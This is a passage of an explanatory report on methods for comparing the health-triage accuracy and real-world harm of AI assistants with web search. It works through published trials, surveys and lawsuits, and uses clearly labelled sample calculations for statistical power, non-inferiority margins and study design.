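The German trial found no overall change in accuracy after people read ChatGPT's advice, but that average combined changes in opposite directions. Each participant read one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from ChatGPT or Ada and chose again. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

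| Correct choice | Right before ChatGPT | Right after ChatGPT | Right before Ada | Right after Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| See or call a doctor | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 |
| Self-care | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 |
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |

After reading ChatGPT's advice, five fewer people missed an emergency, but ten more wanted care they didn't need. ChatGPT did not improve accuracy overall, and Ada did much better on that measure. The gap between them is much smaller when measured by expected harm. With the severities used earlier (100 points for a missed emergency and 5 for unnecessary care), ChatGPT lowers expected harm by 450 points and Ada by 545. Those severities are invented, and 5 points is probably too many for an unneeded doctor's appointment. A lower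 value would shrink the gap further.

The improvement in emergencies is uncertain, because only 22 people in each group had an emergency case and neither group's change was statistically significant. The fall in correct self-care decisions after ChatGPT's advice and the rise after Ada's were both significant. Some people might have changed their answers on reflection without any advice, but random assignment makes that equally likely in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between the tools.

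Kopka and colleagues also report how often people changed a wrong decision to a right one, or a right one to a wrong one, after seeing advice, but these counts conflict with their other results. They count 170 people in the Ada group who started out wrong and received correct advice, although only 141 people in that group started out wrong. The rest of the data still give rough limits. In the ChatGPT group, 50 people changed their answer and the number who were right fell by two, so at most 24 people went from wrong to right and at most 26 went from right to wrong. In the Ada group, 80 people changed their answer and the number who were right rose by 34, so between 34 and 57 people went from wrong to right and at most 23 went from right to wrong.

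The trial's main weakness is that the researchers entered the cases themselves and showed participants the finished result, so participants couldn't leave out a symptom or ask a follow-up question. The trial therefore isolates how people respond to advice, but it doesn't test how they use an assistant. It also had no search group, so it can't show whether either tool is better than searching the web for the symptoms.

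### How information gets lost in both directions

In the Oxford trial, the models alone outperformed the people using them by about 60 percentage points at naming the condition and 12 at choosing an action. The researchers read about 30 of the conversations to find out why. People often gave incomplete or wrong information and tended to reveal details gradually. The models sometimes misinterpreted this information or gave misleading replies. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants did not always notice, remember or believe it.

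If people rarely name a condition that the model has not mentioned, their accuracy depends on two rates:

share who name the right condition ≈ share whose model mentions it × share of those who pick it up

If 35% of people name the right condition, the model could have mentioned it in half of conversations and 70% of those people included it in their final answer, or mentioned it in 70% of conversations and half included it. Having the model ask more questions would help most in the first case, and having it give shorter, clearer answers would help most in the second. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking every transcript for the right condition and comparing it with the person's final answer. Thirty conversations are enough to show that both problems exist, but too few to show which is larger.

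The kind of mistake people make may also depend on whether information is lost in what they tell the assistant or in what it tells them. Leaving out a warning sign makes a case look milder, as it did for the participant who called the headache "terrible" and was told to rest, so it tends to cause under-triage. Long answers can instead cause over-triage. In a separate part of their study, Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 people who had used ChatGPT or Ada. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of possible causes, or confused when the advice contradicted their own view, and decided to see a doctor quickly to be safe. One had been fairly sure that the case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. This fits the randomised part of the study, in which 39 people chose more urgent care after reading ChatGPT's advice and 11 chose less urgent care.

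People sometimes get better results with a tool than it produces alone. Before the Queensland study began, Simmich pasted the scenarios into Copilot three times, and it scored 58.2%, ten points less than participants later achieved with it. They may have opened the websites it cited, asked follow-up questions or tried again after an obviously wrong answer. The comparison is rough because Simmich made only three attempts, about two months earlier, and Copilot may have improved in the meantime. The tasks may also explain some of the contrast with Oxford, since people can check a clinic's address on its website but have no simple way to check a wrong explanation of a headache.

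### Assistants that ask questions first

Doctors don't expect patients to know which details matter, so they ask about them. Family physician Kenny Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that assistants will have to get much better at asking such questions before they can triage people safely. In two studies, Google has tested assistants that ask for details. One study measured whether people liked this, and the other measured whether it led to more accurate diagnoses.

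In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues adapted Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask about a person's situation and called the result a "Wayfinding AI". In the main test, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both the adapted and the ordinary version, in random order. The adapted version asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. People found it more helpful and better suited to their situation. Conversations about the cause of symptoms were also longer with the adapted version, averaging 5.0 turns instead of 3.3. But people did not clearly prefer it for a future question, and the researchers did not check whether either version's answers were correct.

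In an earlier round of interviews, only one participant in ten directly answered the adapted version's questions. The questions came in the middle or at the end of long replies, so people overlooked them or took them as points to think about. Asking someone like Nadia how quickly her headache began is only useful if she sees the question and replies. Sayres and colleagues then put the answer in a separate column and left only the questions in the main conversation. The main test therefore changed both the layout and the assistant's behaviour, so it can't show how much each contributed.

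Breda and colleagues measured how accurately an assistant suggested diagnoses for people who were actually ill. Through an app for Fitbit fitness trackers, participants described their symptoms to one of five versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation. Two asked the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse, and two chose their own questions. Participants could later report what a doctor had diagnosed. An answer counted as correct if that diagnosis was among the assistant's five suggestions.

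All four versions that asked questions were significantly more accurate than the one led by the user. Accuracy was 77.5% with the medical-school questions and 72.1% for the versions that chose their own. The paper reports an average gain from asking questions of 27.57%, but doesn't make clear whether this is relative or in percentage points. The user-led version would have been right about 59% of the time if the figure is relative, and about 47% if it is in points.

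This is the best evidence so far that asking questions reduces the information lost between person and model, but there is some uncertainty about who ended up in the comparison. About 40,000 people enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation, and clinicians assessed 517 cases in which someone had reported a diagnosis. If long interviews drove away impatient people, those who stayed may have been better at describing their symptoms, which would make the versions that asked questions look better than they are. But the researchers also excluded conversations with too little information for a plausible diagnosis. This probably removed more weak conversations from the user-led version and made the benefit of asking questions look smaller than it is.

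More accurate suggestions also don't guarantee safer decisions. Someone given five possible causes, including the right one, could still choose the wrong level of care, as the German interviews suggest. The study did not score what people decided to do, and it had no search group. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to a search engine, an ordinary assistant or one that asks questions first, then recording what care they chose. It would also need to count everyone who gave up before the assistant finished its questions, because they would have received no advice even if their symptoms were dangerous.

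### What "no significant difference" means

Two tools may differ in quality even when a study finds no significant difference between them. For example, Breda and colleagues describe the medical-school questions and the assistant's own questions as performing comparably, because the difference of 5.4 points was not significant. If the 517 assessed cases were spread evenly over the five versions, the 95% interval would run from about 3 points in favour of the assistant's own questions to about 14 in favour of the medical-school ones, a range that includes both no difference and a large one.

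The same problem affects the headline result of the Oxford trial, that assistants were "no better" than other methods at guiding people to care. The trial found no sign that these models helped people choose better care than their usual sources did. Some readers will conclude that assistants are useless, and others that they are at least no worse. Whether the models were no worse depends on how large a disadvantage the confidence interval rules out.

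A non-inferiority margin makes this explicit. Before the trial starts, the researchers state the largest disadvantage they would accept, such as 5 percentage points. They then calculate the interval for the assistant's accuracy minus the search engine's, and call the assistant non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above −5. These are the possible conclusions for some invented intervals:

| Interval for assistant minus search | Conclusion with a margin of 5 points |
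|---|---|
| +1 to +7 | Better than search |
| −3 to +5 | No worse than search by more than the margin |
| −4 to −1 | Worse than search, but within the margin |
| −12 to +8 | Inconclusive |
| −12 to −6 | Worse than search by more than the margin |

Confidence intervals of −3 to +5 points and −12 to +8 points would both count as "no significant difference", but only the narrower one is reassuring. In the Queensland study, the interval for giving a correct helpline number was −33 to +3 points. That difference was not significant, but Copilot would still fail to show non-inferiority on the task, even with a generous margin of 10 points.

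A smaller margin requires more people. If the two tools are equally good and researchers want an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / Δ²

where p is the share who choose correctly and Δ is the margin. The factor of 15.7 also limits the chance of wrongly passing a tool that is worse by exactly the margin to 2.5%. If 44% choose correctly, as in the Oxford trial, a margin of 10 points needs about 390 people per group, 5 points needs 1,550 and 2 points needs 9,700. Rare harms need far larger numbers.

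Participants who ignore their assigned tool and guess can also make a bad assistant seem no worse than search, because their guesses make the two groups' results more alike. Recording people's decisions before they use the tool, as the German and Chinese researchers did, helps reveal this by showing whether they changed their minds afterward.

An assistant could stay within a margin for overall accuracy and still be dangerous. In the German trial, accuracy with ChatGPT fell by only 0.6 points, while correct self-care decisions halved. If participants had instead missed more emergencies and made fewer unnecessary visits, overall accuracy could have changed just as little. Researchers therefore need either separate margins for under-triage and over-triage, with a much tighter one for missed emergencies, or a single margin for the severity-weighted score.

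Even the Chinese trial is probably too small to test a tight margin for emergencies. A quarter of its vignettes are emergencies, which gives about 795 people per group if the groups are equal in size. If 50% to 70% of them choose correctly, that is enough people to test a margin of six or seven percentage points. An assistant could pass that test and still leave several more people per hundred emergencies without urgent care than web search does.

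## From study answers to real harm

An assistant's wrong answer can harm someone with a headache like Nadia's only if they choose the assistant over their other options, find nothing elsewhere that corrects the answer, and act on it. The resulting delay in treatment must also cause damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. Researchers have some evidence about each of these steps, but very little of it compares an assistant with web search.

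### Real symptoms

Most of Levine and Mehrotra's participants chose the right level of care for emergency vignettes before they searched. People with real symptoms may do worse. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* drew on 12,000 interviews between a symptom checker and its users. Of the users who reported symptoms of any of five life-threatening conditions, 53.5% had not planned to seek urgent care and 33.5% had not planned to seek any care.

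No doctor had diagnosed these people, and chest pain often turns out to be indigestion. Some users may also have clicked through the question about their plans to reach the part they wanted. But some of the gap probably comes from who uses such a tool. People who are certain they are having a heart attack call an ambulance, so those who look up their symptoms are more likely to be in doubt. If more real users than vignette readers start with the wrong plan, a tool has more chances to correct a mistake and fewer to turn a right decision into a wrong one. Both search engines and assistants could then do more good in real life than in vignette studies.

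### Why assistant users differ from people who search

Wardle and colleagues describe two US surveys. In one, 32.6% of 2,002 adults had used language models for health questions. Of these, 62% still usually tried a search engine first, and 14% tried a model first. In the other, people who had used ChatGPT for health information averaged 32.8 years old, compared with 39.1 for those who had not. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people from a website for paid research participants in May 2024. Assistant use was associated with being younger and, more strongly, with a favourable view of AI. *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care* summarises earlier research that also links symptom app use to higher income or status, being female and anxiety about one's health.

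Young people have fewer heart attacks, so simply comparing injuries would make assistants look safer than they are. Comparing unnecessary doctor visits would make assistants look more harmful than they are, because anxious people see doctors more often.

*AXA research shows AI is driving people to delay care*, a UK survey by the insurer AXA Health, compares 1,000 AI users with 1,000 non-users. It reports that 59% of AI users had put off seeking help after digital reassurance, compared with 23% of non-users, and that 59% of AI users had sought care they didn't need, compared with 27% of non-users.

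The first gap could arise just because AI users look up symptoms more often, although the headline attributes it to AI. If every lookup, with any tool, had an 8.5% chance of making someone put off care, 23% of people would have put off care at least once after three lookups, and 59% after ten. The survey gives some reason to suspect that AI users do more lookups, because 59% of them said that one question always or often leads them to ask more. To compare the tools themselves, researchers would need to count delays per question, among people with similar symptoms.

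### Checking the answer elsewhere

Yun and Bickmore also asked people what they had done with health information from each source over the past year.

| | Assistants | Search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the survey | 63 | 291 |
| Cross-checked the information | 12 (19%) | 144 (49%) |
| Followed the information or advice | 30 (48%) | 184 (63%) |

Assistant users cross-check advice less often than search users, which increases the harm from wrong advice, but they also follow advice less often, which reduces it. Suppose each tool wrongly tells 10 in 100 people with an emergency to stay at home. Suppose also that cross-checking exposes half of these mistakes, and that everyone who doesn't follow the advice goes to hospital. At the survey's rates, about 9 assistant users and 7.5 search users would still believe the wrong advice after checking. But fewer assistant users would follow it, so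 4.3 of them would stay at home, compared with 4.8 search users. If checking exposed a slightly different share of mistakes, more assistant users than search users could stay at home.

The people most at risk are those who follow advice without checking it, and Yun and Bickmore do not report how many did so. Based on their totals, the share could be anywhere from 29% to 48% of assistant users and from 14% to 51% of search users. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the survey which group relies more on unchecked advice.

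The percentages also count people rather than questions, so someone who searches every week has more chances to check a result than someone who tried ChatGPT once. Nearly everyone in the survey used search engines, so most assistant users appear in both columns. 85% of search users asked about conditions or symptoms, compared with only 54% of assistant users, and an answer about chest pain needs more checking than an exercise plan.

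How people check may matter as much as how often. Of the 132 ways they named of checking search results, 40 were asking a health professional, but none of the 16 ways they named of checking an assistant's answer involved one. Most of those 16 were Google searches or well-known health websites, which may not help much, since Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that search engines also did badly on the questions every model got wrong. More reassuringly, KFF found that most people who asked AI about their physical health later saw a provider, although they may not have asked the provider to check the AI's answer.

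*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a diary study, followed 25 patients in China for four weeks. Of their 587 entries about seeking advice, 478 involved only AI assistants, 80 involved both an assistant and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician. Twenty-two of the patients still saw a doctor during the study. The patients used assistants for the many smaller questions that came up between visits.

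Some of their decisions were more serious. One patient with an inflamed ear went to hospital at once because the two assistants she asked both treated the problem as severe. She also complained that the answers made her condition sound very serious. Another patient had only one round of a treatment her doctor had recommended, because an assistant warned that more could damage tissue, and her doctor later agreed. A third patient's doctor wanted to schedule surgery the same day, but she would not commit until she had discussed it with the assistant and her family.

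These cases show that assistants can lead people to get care sooner, and can also lead them to question or delay what a doctor recommends. They don't show how often either happens. The patients were 25 years old on average, and all had used assistants before. Cao and colleagues paid $1.50 for each entry that described a consultation, which gave people a reason to consult more often. They also excluded ten participants whose entries were too brief or irrelevant.

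### Acting on the advice

Most evidence about whether people follow advice comes from asking them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that research on trust in chatbots for self-diagnosis relies largely on people's intentions rather than their observed behaviour. A typical example is an October 2025 poll in EMARKETER's *Gen Z and millennials will delay doctor visits*. Among the youngest adults who had used AI to check symptoms, 39% said they would put off seeing a doctor if the AI rated their problem as low-risk, while 36% said they would book an appointment anyway.

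Surveys can also leave out the people most relevant to measuring harm. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 AI users in China, who often relied on it for informal triage and for looking after themselves in the meantime. They then surveyed 546 people, all of whom had also seen a health professional in the past six months, so the survey missed anyone whom an assistant had persuaded not to see one during that time.

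The largest comparison of intentions, *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), covers 116,890 completed sessions on a public website in 2025. It compares two triage tools made by Infermedica, which also ran the study. One uses set questions with fixed answers, and the other is a chatbot built on a language model. The same statistical engine determines the questions and advice in both, so any difference should come mainly from the form of the conversation or from differences between the people who chose each tool. The table shows how many of those who answered a question about their plans intended to follow the advice.

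| Advice | Chatbot | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% of 625 | 61.9% of 525 |
| Emergency department | 23.7% of 723 | 10.5% of 949 |
| Ambulance | 11.5% of 339 | 4.9% of 554 |
| All levels, including appointments | 34.3% of 5,104 | 29.2% of 5,968 |

Conversation seems to make people more willing to follow advice, especially when it is urgent. But only 31.2% of chatbot users and 5.9% of questionnaire users answered the question about their intentions. Assuming the questionnaire users who didn't answer were like those who did, the overall difference would disappear if 27% of the chatbot users who didn't answer intended to follow the advice, compared with 34.3% of those who answered. Also, 54% of people who started the chatbot reached a recommendation, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Marecka and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but not for how ill people were or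 how comfortable they were with typing.

The low figures for emergency advice are hard to interpret because some people may have been trying out a free website with an imaginary illness, and others may have been unable to afford an emergency department visit. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker*, an older survey about a different symptom checker, reports that 14 of the 26 patients advised to go to an emergency department said they went.

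The Portuguese study *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) compared what patients said they would do with what they did. The patients used the symptom checker Ada through the app of CUF, a private healthcare network, and stated their plans before and after reading Ada's report. The researchers looked for visits in CUF's records over the next 14 days and emailed patients who had no recorded visit. Only 41% of 717 people took the kind of care they had first planned. Even the plan they stated just after reading the report matched what they did in only 45% of cases.

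A panel of doctors judged several hundred cases in which people did not go to an emergency department. They considered 30% of the original plans appropriate, 35% of the plans after the report, and 64% of the care people received. A study that measured only stated plans, as vignette trials do, would have found a gain of about 5 percentage points instead of 35.

The 35 points do not measure the effect of Ada's medical advice, however. After stating their second plan, patients saw links for booking video consultations and same-day appointments, and a convenient appointment may have changed more decisions than Ada's report did. Symptoms also get better or worse over two weeks, and the study had no control group to account for this. When comparing assistants with search engines, a booking button could therefore matter as much as the quality of the answer, but a vignette trial would not detect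 its effect.

### From a decision to an injury

Many wrong decisions do no lasting harm, because the illness passes or the person seeks help when it gets worse. In the Portuguese study, 207 people sought less urgent care than they had first planned. Five of them (2.4%) needed observation in an emergency department 3 to 11 days after the assessment, for problems such as complications of tonsillitis and worsening jaundice. Of 132 people who went directly to an emergency department, 13 (9.8%) had to return.

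This does not show that less urgent care was safer, because the people who went straight to an emergency department were probably sicker. Cotte and colleagues may also have missed some of the worst outcomes. Private hospitals in Portugal ask for a large deposit on admission, so many patients go to public hospitals, whose records were not linked to the study.

Without better data on outcomes, an evaluator might estimate real harm by multiplying a vignette result by a series of assumed rates, but the estimate would be very uncertain. Suppose assistant users miss 3 more of every 100 emergencies than search users do. If 5% of health questions concern emergencies, 60% of the extra mistakes go uncorrected, 50% of those people act on the mistake, and 10% of the delays cause severe harm, the result is 4.5 extra severe harms per 100,000 questions. Those four percentages are guesses, and with ranges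 of 2% to 10%, 40% to 80%, 30% to 70% and 5% to 20%, the result could be anywhere from 0.4 to 34. The calculation also assumes that the rates of correction, action and harm are the same for both tools, which the survey of cross-checking gives reason to doubt.

### How many people a study of severe harm needs

The alternative is to count severe harms directly, but because they are rare, this takes a very large study. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

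n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who come to severe harm with search and with the assistant. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Together they give a factor of 7.85. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the calculation is

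7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

The table repeats this for outcomes that are ten times as common and ten times as rare.

| Rate with search | Rate with assistant | People per group | Expected cases in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 | 170 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | 190 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,000 | 200 |

The last column shows that a study needs close to 200 cases of harm to detect a 50% rise, however rare the harm is. An outcome that is ten times as rare therefore takes about ten times as many participants.

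*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya in which 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 patients in the group with AI and 94 in the other. After adjustment, the odds ratio for failure with AI was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The trial was large enough to rule out a 50% rise in the odds of failure but not a small rise, and it did not establish whether AI helped. Clinicians used the tool, not patients, so the trial did not measure what happens when people ask an assistant at home.

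Those researchers could follow patients who had already come to a clinic, but recruiting people online is harder. CUF invited 33,746 app users to take part in the Portuguese study, and the researchers learned what 721 of them did. At that rate, a study would need about 725,000 invitations to get 7,700 people per group, and more than 7 million to get 78,000 per group.

Researchers need fewer participants if they recruit people at higher risk, such as those over 65 with chest pain. If severe harm is ten times as common among them, the trial can be about a tenth of the size. But bad advice is also most dangerous for these people. Cotte and colleagues told participants not to use the tool in an emergency, which was sensible but removed many of the cases in which severe harm was most likely.

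### Under-triage as a stand-in for harm

Under-triage is more common than severe harm and can be scored on the day of the decision, so it is tempting to measure it instead. By the same formula, detecting a rise in under-triage from 10% to 15% of emergencies takes only 680 people with emergencies in each group. The substitution works if the two tools miss similar emergencies and cause similar delays, and if their users are equally likely to act on the advice.

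It misleads when the missed emergencies differ. In this invented example, tool A mostly misses broken wrists, and tool B mostly misses bleeding around the brain:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 15% | 10% |
| Delays that cause severe harm | 2% | 20% |
| Severe harms per 1,000 emergencies | 3 | 20 |

Tool B has the lower rate of under-triage but causes almost seven times as much severe harm. To avoid being misled by the rate alone, researchers can have doctors estimate the danger of each delay before learning which tool the person used.

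People can also under-triage themselves after a tool gives correct advice. In the Portuguese study, Ada correctly advised emergency care for one patient with pneumonia and another with a suspected broken wrist, but one saw a primary care doctor and the other a specialist. The advice can also change after the first reply, and the ChatGPT Health test covered only that reply. Researchers should therefore score the person's final decision as well as the first reply.

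The right answer can depend on the day of the week. CUF's clinics close from Saturday afternoon until Monday, leaving only video consultations and the emergency department, so an emergency visit that doctors would call unnecessary on a Tuesday might be reasonable on a Sunday. Some harms also have nothing to do with triage. The man who poisoned himself with bromide was not deciding how urgently he needed care, so a study of under-triage would have missed his case.

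### What incident reports can show

Two recent lawsuits show the kind of harm people attribute to assistants. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers one that accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers the other, which concerns advice about a man's mental health treatment. These are allegations, but a well-documented incident can prove that a kind of harm is possible and reveal how it happened. Anyone can then turn it into a test, as Illingworth did with the bromide question. The chatbots gave better answers in that test, which shows how quickly an incident can become outdated as evidence about current products.

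Incident reports cannot show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows what share of cases becomes public. Ten public cases could mean 100 actual cases if one in ten becomes public, or 100,000 if one in 10,000 does. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many people asked similar questions. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, so even a harm that affected one in a million of them would produce about 300 cases a week.

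The reports also can't show whether assistants are more dangerous than search engines. A person who follows bad advice from a web page may not remember which page it was, and journalists have less reason to write about it because bad health advice on websites is no longer news. An assistant has a well-known name and often keeps a record of the conversation, which makes it easier to file a lawsuit or write an article.

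Harm that an assistant prevents usually goes unreported. Suppose someone with symptoms of a life-threatening illness plans to do nothing, then asks an assistant, goes to hospital and recovers. The hospital records the visit like any other, and no one records that the assistant helped prevent a death. A few such stories become public, like that of the Santoso family, but often because a company chose to tell them. Comparing the number of rescues in company announcements with the number of injuries in lawsuits would therefore mostly show how many cases companies publicize and lawyers bring, rather than how often assistants prevent or cause harm.

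### Randomly encouraging people to use one tool

A trial in real life can't easily force people to use a search engine when ChatGPT is on their phone. Researchers can instead encourage a randomly chosen half of the participants to use an assistant for health questions, for example with a free subscription and regular reminders, and encourage the other half to search. Everyone remains free to use either tool, or to call a doctor. The effect of using the assistant is then

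difference in harm between the groups / difference in assistant use between the groups

Suppose 60% of the first group and 30% of the second use an assistant, and the rest search. If severe harm occurs in 1.5% of assistant users and 1% of search users, the two groups' rates will be 1.3% and 1.15%. Dividing the 0.15 percentage point difference by 0.3, the difference in the share using an assistant, gives the true difference between assistant and search users, 0.5 percentage points. This works only if the encouragement affects harm solely by changing which tool people use. Reminders that also made people pay more attention to their symptoms would violate this condition.

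*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used this method in a field experiment with a chatbot. It randomly gave some patients access and used the assignment to estimate the effect of actual use. Among patients who use a chatbot when offered it, use lowered the chance of getting a prescription at a visit by 27 percentage points, and the chance of getting an antibiotic by about 9 points. It raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 16.1 points and lowered the chance of another visit within two weeks by 7 points.

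These are large effects on real care, but they are not measures of harm. Fewer antibiotics may mean less overuse or more untreated infections, and fewer return visits may mean that patients recovered or that they asked the chatbot instead. The comparison group had no access to the chatbot, but researchers had not asked them to search the web. The outcomes also concern visits to doctors, so they leave out people who read an answer and never make an appointment. Two other studies also randomised patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot for referrals, and *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one for primary care.

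The main drawback of encouragement is that it requires a larger study, because many people ignore it and this shrinks the difference between the groups. In the example above, each group would need about 84,000 people instead of 7,700. Paying each participant $10 would cost $1.7 million, not including the cost of checking medical records.

The ethical case for such a trial is fairly strong, since people already use both tools and nobody knows which is safer. Researchers would still need to get participants' consent, tell them clearly to call an ambulance in an emergency, and appoint an independent committee that could stop the trial. A company could run the same experiment far more cheaply by changing its product for some of its users, but people who open an app to ask about chest pain have not agreed to be in a study of whether its advice harms them.

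### Linking conversations to care records

Researchers can also ask users for permission to link their conversations to their medical records, much as the Portuguese study did with Ada. The linked data show which symptoms people mentioned, what advice they received and whether they later reached a hospital. A single, well-recorded outcome makes the work easier. *Medical Consultation and HIV Testing After AI-Based Symptom Check*, by Taguchi, Hirahara and colleagues, looked at doctor visits and HIV tests after people had used a symptom checker.

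But requiring consent changes who is in the study. Cotte and colleagues included only people who agreed to share Ada's report with a CUF doctor, most of whom were planning to see one. Among all 16,158 people who completed an assessment, the share planning to look after themselves rose from 13.7% to 16.9% after they read the report. Among those in the study, it stayed at about 7%. The shift towards self-care therefore didn't appear in the group whose behaviour the researchers could follow.

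OpenAI now has much of the necessary data in one place because users can add their medical records to ChatGPT, as CBS News reports in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records*. With users' permission, independent researchers could compare conversations with later diagnoses. They would also need the same information about people who use web search. Health conversations can reveal an abortion, an addiction or an affair, so the researchers would have to analyze the data in a secure system and export only totals.

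Following people closely raises another problem, because a researcher who reads that someone with Nadia's symptoms is going to bed can hardly justify waiting to see what happens. In their diary study, Cao and colleagues warned patients that the assistants do not replace medical care, but corrected none of the assistants' answers so that they could observe normal use. A study of emergencies could not defend leaving answers uncorrected if its staff read the messages as they arrived. Its researchers could instead analyse old conversations, or intervene and record each intervention as a likely harm.

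### Comparing the regions or dates of a rollout

When a company releases a product in one place before another, researchers can compare how outcomes change in each. The January version of ChatGPT Health, for example, was at first open to only a limited number of users. Researchers need an outcome that gets worse when patients delay care and that hospitals record reliably, such as the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix has already burst when they arrive.

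Suppose that share rises from 20% to 20.5% in a region where an assistant becomes available, and from 20% to 20.8% in a similar region where it does not. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.3 percentage points. Subtracting the second region's change removes the effect of anything that affected both regions equally, such as a hard winter, but not of anything that affected only one, such as a hospital closure.

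This design costs little because hospitals already collect the data. It raises few ethical problems because the researchers change nobody's care and need only totals. It also includes people who would never join a study. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for injuries among the public since assistants became available.

A launch is hard to study this way because it changes the behaviour of only some patients. If one in ten switched from searching to the assistant, an overall change of 0.3 points would mean a change of 3 points among those who switched. Detecting that overall change with 80% power would take about 565,000 cases of appendicitis in each region before the launch and as many again afterwards. The comparison could reveal a very large increase in burst appendixes but miss a smaller one that still injured many people.
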